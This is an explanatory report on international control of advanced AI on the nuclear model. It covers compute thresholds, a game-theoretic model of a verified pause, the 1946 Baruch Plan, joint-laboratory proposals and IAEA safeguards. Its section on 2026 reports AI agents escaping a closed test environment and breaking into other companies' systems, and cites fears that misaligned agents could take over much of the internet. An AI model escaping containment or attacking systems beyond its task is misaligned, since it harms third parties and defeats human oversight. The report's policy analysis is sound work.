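# International control of AGI on the nuclear model, and the UN's AI for Good initiative

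## What is to be controlled, and how arms control works

Proposals for international control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the nuclear model would have states govern the most capable AI systems as they govern nuclear technology, through treaties, inspections and an international agency. Company heads, diplomats and researchers have put forward such proposals since 2023. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has called for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. No treaty yet limits or defines AGI. The United Nations has taken other approaches to AI, including AI for Good, a programme of summits, technical standards and training that its agency for digital technologies, the International Telecommunication Union, began in 2017.

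### From a capability to a number

AGI means, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A treaty would need a more precise definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI systems on each with tests adapted from human psychology. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, though newer models have long since replaced both. Google DeepMind's rival "Levels of AGI" framework treats intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so it gives a treaty no obvious threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (May 2026) said that nobody can tell how close AGI is because it is still unclear how to measure general intelligence.

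Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the word for a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, though they concede that no agreed definition exists. The term has since become less clear in American usage. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so in a federal document of late 2026 the new term can refer to an ordinary chatbot. The order binds only the executive branch. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the 2020 statutory definition of AI stands, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence".

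Developers can also breach a ban on a capability before they know it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Regulators have therefore looked for something they can measure beforehand, and most have settled on compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems.

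To train a model, a developer feeds it huge quantities of data and adjusts the numbers inside it, many billions of them, a little at a time until its output improves. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which specialised chips carry out in data centres. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. How long the run takes follows from simple division:

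time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If a run needs 10²⁶ FLOP, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation is 40%, a data centre with 100,000 chips finishes in about 29 days. The same run would take 289 days with 10,000 chips, and nearly eight years at a hidden site with 1,000. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they have been running can also use the formula to calculate the maximum amount of training done there, without seeing the model.

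*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses the 10²⁶ figure as the trigger for several proposed oversight rules. Such thresholds are used because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and warns against using it to decide which risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act and an earlier US executive order used it mainly as a filter. A treaty would probably rely more heavily on the threshold, since rivals who distrust each other's evaluations of a model may still agree on a count of chips.

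### The parts of an agreement

The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes that definition as the starting point for an economic model of an AI pause, and observes that rivals who did reach agreements, on strategic arms or on ozone-depleting chemicals, relied on terms that the parties could check. The parties to such an agreement go on competing. What they settle is a controlled item, a limit on it, a means of verification, a response to breach, and membership. Any agreement, nuclear or AI, can therefore be described by its answers to five questions:

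1. What is controlled?
2. Above what limit?
3. How do the parties check compliance?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Who takes part, and who can block?

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan sets out to test, shows how these questions might be answered for AI. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause the development of frontier models (the most advanced of their day) in 2035, and resume in 2040. AI capability is limited to the level of top human experts. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Only two states take part, so either can block a decision. The answer to the fourth question comes from Gan's own model, in which a country that catches the other cheating restarts its own programme. Plan A limits capability, but inspectors mostly check compute,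 so inspections might not settle a dispute over whether a given model had crossed the limit.

### The race, and what verification can change

The case for coordination starts from the premise that each developer or state would prefer that everyone hold back but fears doing so alone. Gan illustrates this for two countries with payoffs he chose as examples, not estimates from data. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

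| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs in the cells rest on a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both race. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a joint race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

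A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a starker premise, that a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that premise, a state that slows down for safety loses security unless its rival slows too, so both cut safety work to the minimum.

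Verification lowers the expected payoff from cheating, which is 3.2 if undetected. Suppose inspectors catch a secret advance with probability *p*, and the other country then restarts, leaving the cheat with only 1.0. Cheating has no expected advantage once 2.5 is at least 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which requires a *p* of about 32%. That threshold is lower than one might expect, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three.

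The 32% helps only if three conditions hold. Cheating must be found early enough for the other country to respond before the cheat overtakes it. The other country must prefer restarting to holding back (here it does, 1.0 against 0.6), because otherwise its threat to restart won't deter cheating. The burden of monitoring must also be smaller than the 1.5 each country gains from the bargain. Even then, a joint race remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race as well.

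Gan's main addition is to model how the monitoring a pause requires changes over time. In his example, one country trails the other by six months. If it cheated on the first day of a pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose progress is paused. Because chips keep accumulating during the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months if the cheating begins after a year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. Monitoring therefore has to become faster and more expensive, and shortly before the end of month 19 it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to almost month 32, and doubling the price rules it out from the start. These dates depend entirely on the chosen inputs, but the trend behind them seems more robust. A pause in training that lets the stock of chips grow becomes harder to police every month, unless monitoring gets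 cheaper or the parties come to value the agreement more. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging the design of an agreement by how little it would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. Inspections do well by this test if they keep a cheater from building a large lead undetected.

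*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to pause as long as it believes its rival is pausing too, because winning a race to uncontrollable AI would gain it nothing worth having. Verification would then only need to give each state enough confidence in the other, and could be far from perfect. Which game applies can depend on the estimated risk of catastrophe. If that risk for a lone breakout in Gan's example were 35% instead of 20%, the payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.45, just below the 2.5 for a joint pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

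Much therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues vary that belief in a model of two states. If the states are equally advanced and fear defeat more than disaster, both race. As the perceived cost of losing control rises, a joint pause becomes stable if each trusts the other, and at a high enough cost each would pause whatever the other did. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the laggard is tempted to keep racing. They judge that the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. The American president's public position is some way from supporting one. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said on 29 September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place.

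### Why the demand grew in 2026

Until 2026 most calls to slow down came from outside the leading companies. In June of that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July OpenAI revealed that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had left a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

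A week after that disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, which they said the world lacks. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. As in the payoff table, they reasoned that no company can slow down alone without ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Axios quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway chain reaction, and says that another, his colleague Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which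 built the first atomic bombs.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that the agents in the July incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet, and noted that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown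 in AI development* that Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the call the same day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during any slowdown, and supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. His condition that China not overtake them is in tension with the last step of his plan, which would ask China to accept a limit while it is behind.

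Others object to who is making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a self-regulation accord that commits their companies to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and specifies no penalties, as the Hindustan Times notes. Measured against the five questions, it provides some verification but no consequence for a breach, and all its members are American companies.

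## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and proposals for a joint AGI laboratory

In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, under an international authority. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The Commission considered the American plan and a Soviet counter-proposal during the second half of the year, but neither government would accept the other's terms. Several proposals for AGI revive the American plan's central idea, that one international institution should do the most dangerous work and everyone else should stop doing it.

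### Why inspection alone would fail

The Baruch Plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. The committee asked five consultants for advice. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the group, and its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the group's findings that March and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

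The consultants first considered inspection, and unanimously concluded that no system would work so long as countries could make fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and merely promised not to put it in bombs. Most of the steps are the same for civil and military uses, so an inspector has to judge what the operator intends. The consultants cited an estimate that one plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that able scientists would take up such dreary police work. They also thought that an agency which only inspected would soon fall behind the science, and could hardly search for types of factory it didn't know about. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

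The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous activities itself. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Countries and companies could keep the rest, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and some power stations. The Authority would also do research, even on explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

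Inspection then becomes much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". The approach was workable in theory because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were few.

The consultants also wrongly assumed that fuel for private power stations could be "denatured", or treated so that it could not be used in bombs without a major effort to reverse the process. This is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years when governments first tried to control the atom. The consultants did, however, expect the line between safe and dangerous to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

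The Authority would spread its facilities around the world in a "strategic balance". If one country seized a plant, the seizure would warn the other countries, and they would have plants on their own soil. The consultants named no penalties. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this was deliberate, because they did not want terms that implied mistrust of the Soviet Union.

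### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who thought penalties were the most important part of the plan, to present it. His speech to the Commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

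According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also changed the proposal by leaving mining and refining to private industry and insisting on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect; only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. In a telegram to Washington, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection. Gromyko answered some of the criticism in July. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports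 that he told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

The Soviet position moved somewhat over the next six months, although the Department of Energy's history says that neither side showed the least inclination to move. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to trace the shift that autumn. In October a scientific adviser warned Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority, and the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute, as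 Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune. Holloway doesn't read these moves as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal.

On 30 December, ten states on the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. Talks continued into 1948 with little progress. According to a United Nations record of a Security Council meeting that June, the Soviet delegation was still complaining that almost two years had passed without a treaty banning the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

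The clause on the veto, over which Baruch fought hardest, may have mattered very little. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically almost irrelevant, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. The Commission partly conceded this in the report it adopted, which recognised that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves, and they could do that without a Council vote.

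### Who gives up what, and when

The order of the steps was harder to settle. Each government had something the other wanted it to give up, and whichever went first would be vulnerable if the other did not follow through. The three plans of 1946 dealt with this sequencing problem differently.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | The Authority takes control of raw materials | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | States ban atomic weapons |
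| **American bombs** | The US gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months |
| **Checks** | International ownership, with inspection | International ownership or management, with inspection | A committee under the Security Council |
| **After a breach** | Other states decide how to respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National penalties, with a veto in the Council |

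The United States had bombs, factories and know-how to give up. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, could offer access to its territory and an end to its own secret programme. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have revealed where its uranium lay before the Americans gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have withdrawn with that information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly says that in the last step the United States would give up its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Gromyko's sequence put the whole risk on the United States, which would have disarmed before anyone had looked inside the Soviet Union.

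American officials had worried about this for months. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, proposed starting with shared research, then moving to inspection and a gradual exchange of industrial secrets, and converting the bombs to peaceful uses last. A State Department version a month later allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. This was perhaps easier to agree on, but it removed the main protection that stages offer, that a state can see whether the last promise was kept before it makes the next concession.

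The consultants distinguished handing over factories, which happens slowly and visibly and may be reversible, from sharing knowledge, which can't be undone. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed merely to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. However, the American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition. The consultants told their government that it would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed, a reassurance that would also have confirmed Soviet suspicions.

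A later version of the majority plan, which the General Assembly approved in 1948, tried to solve the problem by having states disarm together. According to the UN record of an Assembly debate, one speaker explained that nuclear fuel would be removed from American weapons at exactly the same moment as from anyone else's. But the Atomic Energy Commission was to declare when each stage had ended and the next could begin, and the Soviet Union had already seen that Commission vote ten to nothing for Baruch's plan.

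### Competing explanations, and the lessons drawn

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved it. The case for blaming Soviet refusal is strong. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before any plan existed. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

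The American terms, however, made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse. Officials in Washington disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan's main structure. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while the American army demobilised. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government was doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

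Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had grown before Baruch presented his plan. Early in 1946, a Soviet spy ring came to light, Soviet forces missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Soviet agents had also worked inside the wartime bomb project, so the American offer to release knowledge in stages was probably worth less to the Soviets than American officials supposed.

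Because the American monopoly was temporary, the United States had a reason to bargain while it still had something to offer, and the Soviet Union had a reason to wait. The consultants expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Gromyko agreed that the monopoly would not last. According to a United Nations record, he told the Security Council that the American proposals came from a wish for a monopoly that no country could keep indefinitely.

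Another of Gromyko's remarks about Stalin may offer the fullest explanation: "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Each leader expected the other to keep or build the bomb and acted accordingly, much like the two countries in Gan's payoff table. A better veto clause would not have changed those expectations, though ordering the steps so that each side could test the other at little risk might have changed them slightly.

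Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome, because it is a single case and historians know far less about the Soviet side. They draw lessons instead from how people behaved along the way. They argue that proposals which would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and politics already feels broken, and that hard-headed people can support them, if only for a time. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, was hawkish about the bomb at first, but supported international control after finding that the American monopoly gave him no leverage over the Soviets. Technical experts also had real influence, although the financier Bernard Baruch then rewrote their plan.

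Their other lessons are less encouraging. Governments improvised with poor information and short-term aims, secrecy got in the way, and trying to cooperate could itself reduce a country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes more simply that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. That is true of 1946, but it leaves out the order of the steps, which a negotiator can change.

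### Three designs for an AI laboratory

The mildest AI counterpart is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly own and pay for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that he favoured an international research collaboration like CERN on the last steps towards AGI, together with a monitoring body like the IAEA. If the laboratory followed CERN's pattern, the member states would own its models. It would not ban AGI work elsewhere, though, just as nobody forbids particle physics outside CERN. The monitoring body is therefore the hard part of Hassabis's proposal, because companies could go on training models as large as they liked unless it had the power to stop them.

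Ian Hogarth, an investor who went on to chair the British government's AI safety body, proposed something stricter in the Financial Times in April 2023. Researchers trying to build what he called "God-like AI" would work on an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and a system could be released for commercial use only when it was provably safe. Hogarth was much less clear about who would own the models or enforce the ban.

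In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of compute, so every model above the limit would belong to the consortium. A global moratorium would make larger training runs illegal anywhere else. To enforce it on outsiders, member states would monitor and control advanced chips, which almost any commercial buyer could purchase untracked at the time. Developers might also have to disclose large runs to international auditors.

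*Taking control* (2023) adds security rules like those governments use for military secrets, such as closed sites, an isolated network and staff clearances. The consortium would study how to control very capable AI, share the benefits of safe systems around the world and stop others from developing advanced AI illegally. The compute limit would allow the consortium to do its research without racing.

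MAGIC is the closest of the three to the Acheson–Lilienthal report and shares its two attractions. Its staff would work at the frontier, so they would know what to look for, and any large training run outside the laboratory would be a breach, whatever the developer meant to do with the model. But the consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to own the uranium, whereas MAGIC would take over the training of large models and leave most of the chips in data centres that also have ordinary uses. An inspector would again have to find out what the operator was doing inside, which is the kind of inspection the consultants thought would fail. They might have been too pessimistic for this case, since a very large training run needs a great many chips for weeks or months, but a closer copy of their scheme would put the biggest data centres under international ownership.

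The European Union's version of the idea is a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The European Commission announced the fund in February 2025 and described the public–private partnership behind the gigafactories as akin to a CERN for AI. The scheme gives European companies and scientists more computing power and is meant to help Europe compete. It does not require any government to accept a prohibition or restrict what developers elsewhere can train.

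### Sequencing when companies hold the lead

MAGIC's order of steps looks more like Gromyko's than Baruch's. MAGIC calls for an immediate restriction on all advanced AI development outside the consortium, and presents chip monitoring as the way to make the moratorium last. The leading developers would therefore stop before anyone could be sure that their rivals had stopped. If the United States and China counted chips first instead, China would reveal its data centres while American companies kept their lead, and Chinese officials could make the same complaint that Gromyko made about Baruch. Both sides would risk less by taking small reciprocal steps, in which each opens a few sites and suspends a few projects before going further. But these steps would take time, and both sides would go on building more capable models in the meantime.

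The last step is harder than it was in 1946. Inspectors can remove the fuel from a bomb and weigh it, but a trained model is a file, and a company that hands over one copy can keep another. A consortium could more plausibly take away the means of training the next model, so the bargain again depends on controlling chips and data centres.

In 1946 the American government also controlled what it was offering to transfer. It owned the bombs, the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, even where contractors ran them. Zaidi and Dafoe list the private sector's leading role as one of the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, along with AI's far wider economic use. To supply MAGIC with the best models and researchers, a government would first have to buy out or compel some of its most valuable companies, and it could not compel their staff to move to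 an international laboratory. Shareholders would also have more to lose than the Hanford contractors, who did not own the plants they ran. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep their frontier models and be asked to slow down together, which is easier for them to accept but harder for outsiders to trust.

The consultants' plan spread the Authority's plants among countries so that no single seizure would be decisive. MAGIC would put the most capable AI in the world, and most of the people who understood it, at one site. Guards and an isolated network might keep thieves out, but they would be much less useful against the host country's government.

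## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an AI counterpart

States and companies own nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts the material inside them to weapons. The consultants of 1946 expected this kind of arrangement to fail. Governments accepted it partly because the agency also offered them benefits. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" tend to copy either the agency's inspections or its work on standards and training, and they have been much vaguer about what countries would get in return.

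### Atoms for Peace and the nuclear bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. By then the Soviet Union had tested a device that used thermonuclear reactions. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American nuclear monopoly had ended years earlier and predicted that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew.

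Eisenhower wanted the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, to give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material against seizure and allocate it to medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. Experts would help countries use the material. Each contribution would also leave slightly less material for bombs, though he expected the first contributions to be small.

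Eisenhower said one virtue of his plan was that it could start without a worldwide inspection system and "the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with one. The plan avoided the problem that Baruch and Gromyko had failed to solve, because no country would have to disarm or open its territory first. Even so, the speech is often remembered as an offer of nuclear technology in exchange for inspection.

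The IAEA's inspections began with its Statute, which governments adopted in October 1956 and which entered into force on 29 July 1957 (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026). The Statute required the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure that whatever it supplied did not serve a military purpose. A country that accepted help therefore had to accept inspectors, but only for the items supplied, and it could run a separate programme without inspection. The fuel bank mattered less than Eisenhower had hoped because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The IAEA did not open a bank of reactor fuel until 2019, in Kazakhstan.

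The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection a general duty for countries without nuclear weapons. They promised not to acquire any, and to place all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. They kept the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", which the Security Council recalled in a 2015 resolution (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

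The treaty does not require these five to accept IAEA inspections. They allow some under "voluntary offer agreements", according to an IAEA text that Energy Jobline (2025) reposted. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only specified items there. Countries without nuclear weapons are therefore subject to the most extensive inspections.

The offer of know-how also carried a risk, because civilian nuclear technology could help a country build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The arrangement predated IAEA safeguards and relied on India's assurances. Rewarding countries for accepting limits on AI poses the same difficulty, since the most attractive reward may be the capability the limits are meant to contain.

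### How safeguards work

The consultants worried in 1946 about having to judge an operator's intentions. To avoid this, the IAEA mostly asks how much material a bomb would need and how quickly a state could turn that material into a bomb. The agency also maps the technical routes by which a state could obtain weapons material. According to the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, it does this without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them.

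The process starts with a declaration in which the state describes each facility's layout, the nuclear material held there and how that material moves through the plant. The state must send preliminary details as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors then check that the finished plant matches the description, and may check again at any time until the state has decommissioned it. The state also divides its facilities into areas and records the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one.

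The IAEA treats this accounting as its most important safeguard. At the end of each period, the operator takes stock, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should hold 110 kg, so if the operator finds only 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Fuel rods are easy to count, but powders and liquids have to be weighed and sampled, and small errors add up.

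In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set the acceptable chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, and used two target levels for detecting a real diversion through accounting, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). If measurement errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who want a 90% chance of noticing that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, need a material balance with a standard error of no more than about 2.7 kg. That is about a third of one per cent of annual throughput for a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year. For a plant ten times larger it is 0.03%, which accounting alone is unlikely to achieve. The 32% chance of detection needed in Gan's example of an AI pause falls between the IAEA's two levels.

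Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements around the material, and some equipment transmits its data to the agency. Inspectors treat a broken seal or an operator's refusal to give them access as a possible anomaly that needs an explanation.

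During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, take samples for laboratory analysis and check the seals. The IAEA assumes that anyone diverting material would try to hide the loss. An operator might overstate shipments, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site until the inspectors leave. Coordinated inspections across a country make borrowing harder, and in some states inspectors can also arrive at random and at short notice.

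The IAEA's threshold for how much missing nuclear material matters is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figures below for quantity and conversion time come from the 2022 glossary, and the detection deadlines come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
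|---|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium, unirradiated** | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| **Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| **Either material in irradiated fuel** | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| **Uranium enriched to less than 20%** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

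Uranium counts as highly enriched once at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The 25 kg refers to that isotope alone, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. The uranium and plutonium figures both allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are higher than the minimum needed for an explosion. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

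The deadlines remain in use. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) cited the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors may work to longer deadlines in countries where they have found no sign of hidden activity.

The deadline looks too generous for metal, because a state could finish the parts in 7 to 10 days, about three weeks before the month is up. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested the process and made every other component, and they exclude transport and final assembly. A government attempting its first bomb would probably take longer.

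### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

All of this helps only if the state has declared the plant. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on whether declarations were correct and had little ability to check whether they were complete. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the development of safeguards and treat 1991 as the end of an earlier stage of the system.

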